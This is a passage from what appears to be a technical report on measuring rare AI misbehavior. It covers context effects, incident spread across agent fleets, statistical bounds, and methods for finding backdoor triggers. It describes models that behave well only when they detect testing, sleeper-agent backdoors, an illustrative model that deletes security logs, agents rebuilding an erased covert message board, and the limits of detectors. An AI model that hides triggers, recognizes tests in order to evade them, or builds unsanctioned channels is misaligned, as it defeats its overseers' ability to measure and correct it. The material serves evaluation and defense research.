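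A shared context leaves the average rate alone and only makes incidents cluster. Spread also raises the average. Let R be the average number of further incidents that each incident causes by entering other copies' contexts. Suppose that incidents start by pure chance, as in mechanism C, so that 1,000 copies produce one a day without any help from each other. If every copy is equally likely to read the bad work, the results are roughly as follows:

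| R | Expected incidents per day | Chance of a large outbreak that day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 | None |
| 0.8 | 5 | None |
| 2 | 440 | 55% |

When R is below 1, each chain of incidents dies out, and the total is about 1/(1 − R) times the number that started by chance. When R is above 1, a single incident can set off an outbreak that reaches much of the fleet, about 800 of the 1,000 copies at R = 2. Tests on isolated copies would show 1 bad episode in 1,000 in all four rows, because they measure only how often incidents start.

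R is roughly the number of copies that read a piece of bad work, multiplied by how much reading it raises each copy's chance of misbehaving. In Vaid's networks, having a cheating neighbor was associated with a 42-percentage-point increase in an agent's chance of cheating, and each agent had six neighbors. That would make R about 2.5 at the start, though this is probably too high because some of those agents had several cheating neighbors or would have cheated anyway. R was zero on the second problem, and also for Claude Opus 5.5 in the experiments with planted records. So, like θ, R isn't a fixed property of the weights. It also depends on the task and on who can read what, which the company running the fleet can partly control.

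A trigger that spreads can also persist from one day to the next. In the year-long example, the fleet got a fresh context every day. Suppose instead that the trigger gets into a shared memory or codebase, and that someone has only a 10% chance of removing it each day. If the trigger still has a 1% chance of appearing the day after a clean day, it will eventually be present on about 9% of days, and the average rate will rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 9 in 1,000.

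Clearing the shared record every day would bring the rate back down, unless the copies quickly recreate what was there, as they did at OpenAI. On July 6, the company replaced the server that agents had been using as an earlier message board, which erased all their messages. The tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day the agents had built a new board. OpenAI later reviewed how it had trained the research model behind most of the attack and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels like this one.

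## How can an experiment separate context effects from sampling noise?

An experiment can separate context effects from sampling noise by running the same model several times in each of many contexts. Runs in the same context differ only because of sampling noise. If the averages for different contexts vary by more than this noise can explain, the contexts account for the rest.

### Repeated runs

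Suppose an experimenter draws m contexts at random from the deployment distribution and runs the model r times in each. Write σ²e for the variance from sampling noise and σ²c for the variance between contexts (e and c are only labels). If p̂ is the share of bad runs in one context, the estimate of the noise there is

p̂(1 − p̂) × r/(r − 1).

The spread among a few runs tends to be too small, and the factor r/(r − 1) corrects for this. Averaging over all contexts gives an estimate of σ²e.

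Next, the experimenter calculates s², the variance of the context averages. Even if every context carried the same risk, these averages would have a variance of σ²e/r by chance. Subtracting this leaves the estimate

σ²c = s² − σ²e/r.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to programming tests. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is σ²c / (σ²c + σ²e). *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers report this correlation alongside an agent's accuracy.

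The table shows two possible results from 1,000 contexts with ten runs each. In both, 10 of the 10,000 runs are bad.

| | Bad runs concentrated | Bad runs scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts with one, two and three bad runs | 3, 2 and 1 | 10, 0 and 0 |
| Variance of the context averages | 0.000199 | 0.000099 |
| Variance expected from noise alone | 0.000089 | 0.000100 |
| Estimated variance between contexts | 0.000110 | Just below zero |
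| Estimated ρ | 0.11 | 0 |

A variance can't be negative, so the experimenter would treat the estimate for the scattered runs as zero. The concentrated result is typical of mechanism B (a trigger that appears in 1% of contexts and works 10% of the time), where the true ρ is 0.099. Under mechanism C (pure chance), the chance that at least one context will have two bad runs is only about 4%. But mechanism B produces no such context about 7% of the time, so a scattered result doesn't rule it out.

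This method fails with one run per context. The formula for the noise divides by r − 1, which is zero, and the variance of the results is about μ(1 − μ) under every mechanism. Running 10,000 different contexts once each would give a better estimate of the average rate than the experiment in the table, but it would not show how much of the variance comes from context unless the experimenter had recorded a feature that many of the contexts share.

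Testing one model, however thoroughly, gives no estimate of how much trained models vary. Estimating that variation takes a crossed design, in which several trained models each run repeatedly in every context. If each model runs only once per context, the interaction between weights and context can't be separated from sampling noise. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), several language models scored the same texts, and the leftover variance combined noise with real differences in how particular models score particular texts. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), a study of how 16 models rate school lessons, had the same problem with its highest-order interaction.

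Repeated runs also have to be independent. Zhou and colleagues note that a provider might reuse stored answers or change its servers during a test. Stored answers would make runs look more alike than they are, and so exaggerate the effect of context. If different contexts run on different days, a change to the servers could also exaggerate that effect. An agent's files and tools have to be reset before every run, or one run's mistakes become part of the next run's context.

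### How many contexts, and how many runs in each?

The variance of the estimated average rate is

σ²c/m + σ²e/(mr).

Adding runs in the same contexts reduces only the second term, while adding contexts reduces both. Compared with mr independent runs, each in its own context, the variance is larger by the same design effect as for copies that share a context,

1 + (r − 1)ρ.

With ρ = 0.099 and ten runs per context, the design effect is 1.89, so 1,000 runs spread evenly over 100 contexts give as much information as about 530 independent runs.

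That is far too few to measure a rate of 1 in 1,000, because the standard error would be about 0.0014, which is larger than the rate. Reducing the error to a tenth of the rate would take about 100,000 independent runs, or 189,000 runs in sets of ten.

Repeating contexts can still make sense because new ones may be expensive. Someone may have to write a realistic task, fill a server with plausible files and check that everything works. For a fixed budget, the number of runs per context that gives the most precise average is

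r = √[(cost of a new context / cost of a run) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If a new context uses as much of the budget as ten runs and ρ is 0.099, the best number of runs per context, r, is about 10. If it uses as much as one run, the best r is 3. With a deterministic trigger and no other misbehavior, ρ is 1 and the formula gives r = 0, which in practice means running each context once.

However, this formula applies only to estimating the average rate. The experimenter needs at least two runs per context to estimate σ²c, even when one would be best for the average. Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot of two or three runs per problem, which also provides the ρ that the formula requires.

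They tested 16 models on 99 programming problems with two prompts, running each combination five times. The values of ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, and about 80% of problems had either five passes or five failures. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. Treating all runs as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for conclusions about new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for conclusions about those 99. Risk estimates nearly always concern new contexts, so the experimenter usually needs the wider interval. These values of ρ probably don't carry over to misbehavior, because they come from coding tests with low sampling randomness.

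When failures are rare, a two-stage experiment needs far fewer runs than repeating every context. Suppose an experimenter runs 10,000 contexts once each, finds ten failures, and then runs each of those ten contexts 30 more times. Under mechanism B, we would expect about 30 failures in these 300 extra runs, compared with 0.3 under mechanism C. This comparison must exclude the original ten failures, because the experimenter chose those contexts for having failed. For the same reason, the estimate of the average failure rate can't include the extra runs.

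### A large experiment on preferences

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, June 2026) describes an experiment with many repeats in a few contexts. The researchers asked five models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between pairs of options. In one context, the model saw only the question. In the other four, it had to make the choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The researchers collected over 1.2 million choices.

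In one part of the experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has cooler people and which has a higher life expectancy. The researchers repeated every comparison 20 times in each context, with the two countries in both orders. For each trait and each pair of contexts, they then tested whether the model's choices differed. They also tested Llama-3.3-70B with reworded questions and with different temperatures (the setting that controls how random the sampling is):

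| What changed | Tests that found a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

About 5% of tests would come out significant at the researchers' threshold even if nothing had an effect, so the result for temperature is what chance would produce. The result for wording isn't clearly different from chance either, since three or more significant tests out of 30 would occur about 19% of the time if the tests were independent. The deployment context clearly affected the model's choices.

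The 37% is not the share of the variance that comes from context, because the number of significant tests depends on the number of runs. Even a tiny difference becomes significant if the experiment is large enough. The temperature tests show whether a different setting changes the model's typical choice, so they don't measure sampling noise, which is the disagreement among the 20 repeats at one setting. The researchers released all the choices, so others could estimate the variances from them.

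The experiment also measured preferences, not misbehavior. A model that prefers a different country when writing a video script hasn't done anything wrong. And the researchers picked five contexts they expected to be distinct, so the results can't show how much preferences vary across the contexts in which customers actually use the model.

Another part of the experiment bears more directly on risk. The models chose between pairs of 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented, money received and computing power gained by an AI. On average, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, even though the rankings in different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video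 script and for none in the other three contexts, so an experiment that used only the plain question would have missed this. The plain question isn't an average of the other contexts either, because its rankings differed more from the rest than those of any other context except the Reddit post.

### Hierarchical models of test results

The subtraction method handles one level of context, but published hierarchical models can handle several. In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues arrange results by model, domain (such as coding), subdomain, question and repeated attempt. Their models share information between groups by pulling each group's estimate toward the average of the level above, most strongly when the group has few results. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which uses the same software, found that this gave more stable estimates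 on an agent benchmark than resampling whole groups of results.

A Bayesian model also needs priors, which represent what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. Luettgau and colleagues give the log-odds of the overall average a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts about 95% of the probability on rates between 12% and 88%. That is reasonable for accuracy on a benchmark, but a misbehavior rate of 1 in 1,000 is nearly seven standard deviations below the mean. In a simple model with one rate and this prior, 10 failures in 10,000 runs would give a most likely rate of about 0.16% instead of 0.1%. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the most likely rate would still be about 0.5%.

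The priors for variation between groups cause a different problem. In several of their examples, Luettgau and colleagues give the standard deviation of the log-odds between groups a prior with a scale of 0.1. A standard deviation of that size would put the odds in a typical group within about 10% of the average. A trigger can multiply the odds by thousands, so the statistical model would pull its estimate for the one dangerous context strongly toward those for the safe ones. The method doesn't require these priors, and the researchers recommend checking what the priors imply before fitting a model. For rare misbehavior, the analyst should center the prior near the expected rate and allow much more variation between contexts.

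One example is better suited to studying triggers. On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 agent tasks, the AI models tended to succeed in every attempt at a task or in none. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, fitted these results better than one without that variation. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found a similar improvement on two other benchmarks. Their basic statistical model uses only the agent's ability and the task's difficulty, so it has no term for an agent that does unusually badly on a particular task. The beta distribution may capture some of that interaction.

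All these models require someone to decide which questions belong together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) instead uses a program that turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups prompts with similar embeddings. The number of groups is unknown, with a prior centered on about half the number of prompts. The method assumes that all the prompts in a group have the same success rate, and its prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The overall rate is the plain average of the groups' rates.

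The researchers tested this method on four sets of attacks against two small, older models, running each set 25 times. The method predicted new results much better than methods that ignored the groups. But the attacks all had success rates well above zero, and the prior already raised the estimate for the set with the lowest rate, about 4%. When the researchers gave every prompt its own rate, the estimate rose to 7%, because a prompt with no successes in 25 runs gets an estimated rate of 1/27, or 3.7%. Grouping the prompts lowered the estimate to 5%, because the prior then applied to fewer, larger groups. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the version with separate rates would estimate it at about 3.8%.

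Grouping prompts by meaning can also hide triggers. Angell and colleagues found that two wordings of the same harmful request can have very different risks, but the program would probably put them in one group and average them. With an unweighted average over groups, a single odd prompt can count as much as 50 ordinary ones. For a risk estimate, each group's weight should match how often such prompts occur in use.

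When almost every result is zero, the analyst should at least check how much the answer depends on the prior. If no run fails, the subtraction method estimates both variances as zero and can't give a value for ρ, so any estimate of the context effect comes entirely from the prior. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) builds this check into its method by using a range of priors instead of one.

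### Where the method goes wrong

Experimenters often generate contexts by rewording a few tasks, which makes a test look larger than it is. Suppose a test has 20 tasks in 50 wordings each, with one run per wording. If every wording of a task carries the same risk, the test effectively has 20 contexts with 50 runs each. With ρ = 0.099, the 1,000 runs give about as much information as 170 independent runs. In the attack sets that Llewellyn and colleagues studied, treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

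More runs can't correct for choices that stay the same throughout an experiment. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* points out that adding questions, wordings and repeats reduces the random error from each of those sources, but doesn't remove the effects of the temperature and the scoring method. An experiment can measure those effects only by varying these choices.

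Grading errors are harder to spot. Language models usually do the grading, and their mistakes can look like either sampling noise or context effects. Suppose that in mechanism B the grader catches every bad episode but also wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. The apparent misbehavior rate rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. If the false alarms occur at random, the apparent ρ falls from 0.099 to 0.009, and the trigger's effect is hard to distinguish from sampling noise. If the grader instead always flags episodes in a particular 1% of contexts, perhaps because they mention weapons, the apparent ρ rises to 0.92, which looks like a nearly deterministic trigger.

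Real graders make both random and consistent errors. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored the same answers 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance in scores came from the graders' own randomness. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same grader were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because the grader tended to repeat its mistakes. Asking the same grader again therefore reduces only the random errors. When failures are rare, a person can read every flagged episode and check a sample of the others for failures the grader missed.

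Finally, an accurate average can hide the contexts that matter. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 risky prompts on two small open models, first 5 times each and then 150 times:

| | Gemma 3n E4B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 runs | 0.63% | 7.50% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 runs | 0.63% | 7.54% |
| Prompts with an unsafe response, 5 runs | 84 | 771 |
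| Prompts with an unsafe response, 150 runs | 290 | 1,554 |

Five runs were enough to estimate the average but missed most of the prompts on which Gemma could fail. If the risk had been 0.63% on every prompt, about 3,500 prompts would have produced an unsafe response within 150 runs. Only 290 did, and on those prompts Gemma's responses were unsafe about 12% of the time. This is good evidence of a context level in real test data. The pattern resembles mechanism B, but with many more risky contexts.

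Some of it could still be grading error. The automated grader agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 responses, and it flagged about 16% of the responses that the human considered safe. In the full test it flagged a far smaller share of responses, so its false alarm rate there must have been lower, and the 200 probably included many difficult cases. It is therefore uncertain how many of Gemma's 0.63% were really unsafe.

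The researchers also tried to predict which of the prompts that passed all five early runs would fail later. They trained a program on the early results and the text of the prompts, then used it to rank the prompts by risk. The top tenth contained 25.4% of the later failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. Looking for prompts similar to those that had already failed worked nearly as well. An experimenter can therefore use early failures to decide which prompts to run more times, but most of the later failures were outside the top tenth.

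## How much does a clean test lower the probability of a hidden trigger?

How much a clean test lowers the probability of a hidden trigger depends almost entirely on how likely the test was to include the trigger. A thousand clean runs can cut that probability by more than half or not change it at all.

Suppose an analyst sees a 10% chance that training has left a trigger in a model's weights. If the trigger exists, it causes misbehavior every time it appears, and the model never misbehaves otherwise. The analyst runs the model once in each of n different contexts, and nothing goes wrong. Without a trigger, that result was certain. With one, it could happen only if none of the n contexts contained the trigger, and the chance of that is (1 − τ)^n. Here τ is the trigger mass, the share of contexts that contain the trigger, in the distribution from which the test draws. By Bayes' rule, the probability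 that the trigger exists is now

0.1(1 − τ)^n / [0.1(1 − τ)^n + 0.9].

With 1,000 runs, the results are:

| Test | Trigger mass in the test | Chance of a clean result if the trigger exists | Probability of a trigger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 contexts, one run each | 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 contexts, one run each | 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 9.9% |
| 1,000 contexts, one run each | 0 | 100% | 10% |
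| 100 contexts, ten runs each | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 9.1% |

The top row fits the imaginary model that deletes security logs whenever it cleans up a disk. Even if the testers draw tasks from exactly the mix that customers use, they have a 37% chance of never drawing a disk cleanup. Lowering the probability of a hidden trigger to 1% would take about 2,400 clean contexts, or about 240,000 if the trigger appears in 1 context in 100,000.

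If the testers have no server for the model to clean up, the trigger mass in their test is zero, and they would learn no more about the trigger from a million clean runs than from ten. In the bottom row, the testers made 1,000 runs but covered only 100 contexts. A trigger that always works would have caused misbehavior on the first run in its context, so the other nine runs in each context added no information about it.

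An analyst seldom knows the trigger mass. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. After 1,000 clean contexts, the probability that a trigger exists falls only from 10% to 6.8%. But the expected number of bad episodes per million falls from about 220 to about 10, because the test has almost ruled out a trigger mass of 1 in 100. A clean test is therefore much better evidence that any trigger is rare than that none exists. The drop in expected bad episodes holds only if customers' contexts resemble those in the test.

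### The rule of three

A standard statistical shortcut puts an upper bound on the rate of misbehavior after a clean test, without needing a prior. If each run goes wrong with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n clean runs the 95% upper bound is about 3/n.

After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.3%. A fleet with that rate would have 3,000 bad episodes in a million. The testers need 3,000 clean runs to lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, and 3 million to lower it to 1 in a million.

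The n in this rule counts independent draws. If 1,000 runs cover only 100 contexts and the trigger always works, n is 100 and the bound is 3%. The bound applies only to the mix of contexts in the test. It is not the probability that the model is safe, since a model with no trigger and a model that fails 1 time in 10,000 will both usually pass.

### When repeated runs help

Repeating a context helps if the trigger works only some of the time. Suppose that it works with probability q and that the testers run each of m contexts r times. If the trigger exists, the chance of a clean test is

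[1 − τ + τ(1 − q)^r]^m.

The term (1 − q)^r is the chance that a context with the trigger goes well r times in a row. When q is 1, this term is zero whatever r is, which is why repeats add nothing for a trigger that always works. The table compares two triggers that both make 1 episode in 1,000 go wrong, again starting from a 10% chance that the trigger exists:

| Clean test | Always works, in 1 context in 1,000 | Works 10% of the time, in 1 context in 100 |
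|---|---|---|
| 100 contexts, one run each | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 contexts, ten runs each | 9.1% | 5.5% |
| 100 contexts, 100 runs each | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 contexts, one run each | 3.9% | 3.9% |

For the unreliable trigger, 10,000 runs in 100 contexts give about as much information as 1,000 runs in 1,000 contexts.

Repeating each request can also change how two models compare. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B looked no worse than Qwen2.5-7B after one answer to each harmful request. After 10,000 answers to each, the share of requests that Llama had complied with at least once was about 10 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

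Angell and colleagues also sampled from a deliberately less safe version of the model, which gives the same information from fewer runs. They made that version by steering, and corrected for how much more likely steering made each harmful answer. An answer that became 1,000 times as likely counts as one thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, this method can estimate a risk of around 1 in 10,000, although 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answer. It requires access to the model's weights, and it measures the risk only in the contexts that the testers chose.

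### Forecasting misbehavior that the test did not show

A query can still carry some risk of misbehavior when the model's answer is clean, and small risks in a test may help predict larger ones elsewhere. Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on this idea. They call a query's misbehavior rate θ its elicitation probability, and their method extends the trend among the ten riskiest queries in a test.

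For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% begin at θ = 10^−4 and the riskiest 0.1% at 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Forecast risk of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
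| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5% |

This is the same as drawing a straight line on a plot of −log(−log θ) against log n. Extreme value theory predicts such a line for the largest values from many common distributions, though not all.

On queries about dangerous substances, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the figure was 86%. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because they could calculate that without sampling any answers. They also ran a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that test, the method predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time, and it was right in 75% of cases.

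These are good results for such a hard problem, but the forecast depends on only ten queries, so a different test set can give a noticeably different line. The largest simulated deployment was about 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas a popular model answers billions of queries. The forecast also requires test queries to be similar to deployment queries, so Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage or a small beta release.

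The method is also poorly suited to a sharp trigger. If a phrase switches misbehavior on and similar phrases do nothing, the trigger doesn't affect the risk of ordinary queries, so a line through the ten riskiest of them will miss it. The forecast should work better for graded effects, such as those of the marine-themed questions that Dubiński and colleagues put to GPT-4o, because contexts near the trigger already carry some extra risk.

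Later work has mostly refined the inputs to the forecast. Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with direct estimates of harmful answers, but tested the forecasts on rewordings of requests already in the test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that its sampling method could supply more precise elicitation probabilities. Neither paper addresses the case where customers' queries differ from the testers'.

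*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. Its method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produced the most extreme answers, tries variations on them, and repeats. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives an estimate of the probability of the extreme behavior. If the method keeps the top tenth three times and a fifth of the last batch produces the extreme behavior, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

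Eshra and colleagues tried this on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 answers to estimate how often a model writes far too much. The estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, and the researchers say their figures don't measure how common the behavior is in deployment. Their search also depends on the behavior coming in degrees, because it uses slightly longer answers to tell which direction to search in. A trigger that does nothing until the whole phrase is present gives no such direction.

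### Testing on real conversations

The most direct way to match the test to deployment is to use real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI samples real conversations, has the new model write the next reply, and counts the bad replies. The researchers compared predicted and actual rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and made the GPT-5.4 forecast before they knew the outcome.

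In 6 of 9 categories of disallowed content, the simulation gave a better estimate of the rate after release than a test using deliberately challenging prompts. It was more accurate than assuming the old rate would continue in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. It was more accurate in only 3 of the 9 categories where the rate changed less, which is unsurprising because the old rate was then nearly right.

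This is the best available evidence that a test can predict ordinary misbehavior in use, but it is weaker evidence about rare triggers. The rule of three still applies, so bounding a rate at 1 in a million would take 3 million clean conversations, and Eshra and colleagues note that the method loses precision as events become rarer. Past traffic also excludes customers and tools that arrive after the release. In each simulated conversation, another model wrote the assistant's earlier replies, so the test may miss misbehavior that builds on the tested model's own earlier replies.

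### Models that recognize tests

A model may behave well because it has recognized a test. The trigger for misbehavior is then the absence of any sign of testing. The trigger mass is close to one in deployment and close to zero in the test, which is the worst possible combination because the model can pass the test and still misbehave in almost every real context. *Sleeper Agents* describes a crude version, a model that misbehaved when its prompt gave the year as 2024.

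Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model sabotages its work whenever it believes the work is real. Testers give it 1,000 opportunities, and it takes none. If such a model had an independent 1% chance of mistaking each test for real work, it would almost certainly have sabotaged at least one, so the probability falls to about 1 in 200,000. But these mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because all 1,000 tests may share the same software, style of prompt or implausible company. If there is a 99% chance that some shared feature reveals them all as tests, and a 1% chance that nothing does, the probability falls only to 9.9%. A clean result on more realistic tests would therefore lower the probability far more than a clean result on more tests of the same kind.

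The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to find out which features let models recognize tests. Its paper *Investigating models for misalignment* covers three Anthropic models from 2025: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. AISI built a test environment that simulates a coding agent's work inside an AI company. It ran tasks from its own staff's use of Claude Code in this environment, then asked the models to distinguish the results from records of the real sessions. They couldn't do so reliably, so the environment itself no longer revealed much about whether they were being tested.

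The tasks still made AISI's alignment tests recognizable, and when asked, the models could reliably tell them from harmless real work. A test of sabotage has to offer something worth sabotaging, such as research on controlling future models, and that subject alone may look suspicious. The models' ability to recognize tests when asked doesn't show that they noticed without a prompt, or that they would have behaved differently if they had. They mentioned that they might be in a test much less often in the new environment than in the one AISI had started from.

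AISI found no sabotage by any of the three models. But Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to do some of the safety research, and a refusal reveals little about whether the model would have sabotaged the task. AISI also notes that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, which its tests might not catch. The result is good evidence against a model that sabotages safety research readily and carelessly. It does much less to lower the probability of a model that waits for real work, and nobody can say how much without knowing how often such a model would have mistaken the tests for real work.

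### Searching for the trigger

Sampling is a slow way to find a rare trigger. A five-token trigger from a vocabulary of 32,000 is one of more than 10^22 possible sequences, which is too many to try.

One alternative is to optimize a prompt, changing it step by step to make misbehavior more likely. Jones and colleagues point out that the search may find a prompt so strange that it would never occur in use, or get stuck and miss a common one. So a successful search proves that a bad context exists but doesn't give its trigger mass, and a failed search is evidence against a hidden trigger only to the extent that the search would have found one if it existed.

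#### Making the model leak its trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, measured how often a search succeeds on models with known backdoors. Their scanner, which they developed at Microsoft, uses the fact that language models memorize parts of their training data. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that taught them the backdoor, trigger included.
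2. Find pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each piece in front of ordinary questions, and look for signs of a trigger inside the model. The model should largely process the trigger separately from the question, its next words should become more predictable, and its answer should differ from the usual one.
4. Try the ten best candidates and see whether any of them changes the model's behavior.

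The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had made themselves. It caught 36 of the 41 models (88%) whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence, and five of the six whose backdoor inserted security flaws into code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, though with so few, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 21%. False alarms are less of a concern because the scanner also outputs the suspected trigger, which anyone can then try.

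Those 41 models were not typical of every trigger that a model might contain, because each had a fixed phrase as its trigger and had seen it many times in a small set of training examples. If they were typical, a clean scan would lower a 10% probability to 1.3%. That is a larger reduction than 1,000 clean runs would give, and it doesn't depend on how rare the trigger is in use. If the scanner could find only half of the plausible kinds of trigger, a clean scan would leave the probability at 5.9%.

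Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and should be one safeguard among several. Many backdoors currently respond to fragments of their trigger, which makes them easier to find. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only partly match the trigger.

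#### Comparing with a clean model

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of memorization. Their backdoor makes the model quote the villain Voldemort when a prompt expresses obsessive love of Harry Potter in any wording, so there is no fixed trigger phrase for the model to leak.

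Their own method takes a public model that they assume to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behavior but not its hidden behavior, which those prompts never trigger. The researchers then give both models a wider set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ. Prompts near the trigger also rank high, so a tester who would never have written the exact trigger may still notice that the models differ on prompts about Harry Potter. In effect, the method raises the test's trigger mass, because prompts near the trigger can also reveal it.

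On eight backdoored models, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random rankings, on a scale where 1 means that the most relevant topics all come first. The score of 0.40 was for a sleeper agent whose trigger is a literal deployment marker, which has few naturally related topics. The method also worked on possible political censorship in the released model Qwen2.5, which no researcher had planted, scoring 0.54 compared with 0.16 for a random ranking.

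These scores are not detection rates, because someone still has to read the top of the list and recognize a problem, and every model, with or without a backdoor, has some topic at the top. The test prompts came from a language model that was given no information about the backdoors, but the researchers had asked it for a few topics close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include them. The test would miss a trigger if the collection had no prompt related to it.

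#### Working backwards or watching for activation

Sometimes an investigator can guess the bad action but not what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tested this case in 2025 on the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for a change to the activations that would make the model perform the action, then checked which known concepts that change resembled. This recovered the trigger in all three toy backdoors. In one of them, a researcher who knew only the model's fixed response worked out that it reacted to astrology combined with prophetic language.

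The method failed in more realistic settings. The researchers taught one model the false fact that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to work back from the banana warning to peanuts. They found changes that produced the warning, but none of those changes revealed the connection to peanuts. There may be many ways to push a network towards an action, and most may have little to do with what normally causes it.

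Other tools detect a trigger once it appears. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers reading a sleeper agent's activations have scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a classifier rates a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random normal one. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports nearly perfect separation of triggered from normal prompts in 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models that switch languages after a trigger. But its researchers already knew the trigger when they chose which internal features to use, and some features that detected the trigger did not control the behavior.

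Such a detector could monitor a fleet in use, but it can't find a trigger that the test never presents. Its alarms are also less reliable when triggers are rare. If the trigger appears in 1 episode in 1,000, and the detector catches every case but wrongly flags 1% of normal episodes, only about 1 in 11 of its alarms will be correct.

All these methods have been tested mainly on backdoors that researchers built. *Compositional Threat Analysis* found no public case in which investigators had confirmed a learned backdoor in a released model. That is only a weak reason for a low prior on planted backdoors, because practical tools to look for them are recent.

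### Backdoors that nobody can find

Some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice, however good the tools become. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this under standard cryptographic assumptions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a program to approve loans. The company hides a check in the program that flips the decision if the least significant digits of an application form a valid digital signature. Only someone with the secret key can produce such a signature, so the company could sell approvals to anyone.

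The proof covers two situations. If the bank can only run the program, the company can add such a backdoor to any model, and no feasible amount of testing will find a single input on which the altered program differs from the original. If the bank can also inspect the weights and the training data, the result covers only two simple kinds of network, in which the company plants the backdoor by tampering with the random numbers used in training. No efficient method can then tell the altered network from one trained honestly.

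An undetectable backdoor is the extreme case for testing by sampling, because its trigger mass is effectively zero. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the inputs that set it off must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data. This also limits the danger, because customers will practically never set it off by accident. The risk comes from whoever holds the key, and it depends on that person's choices rather than on the mix of contexts in the fleet.

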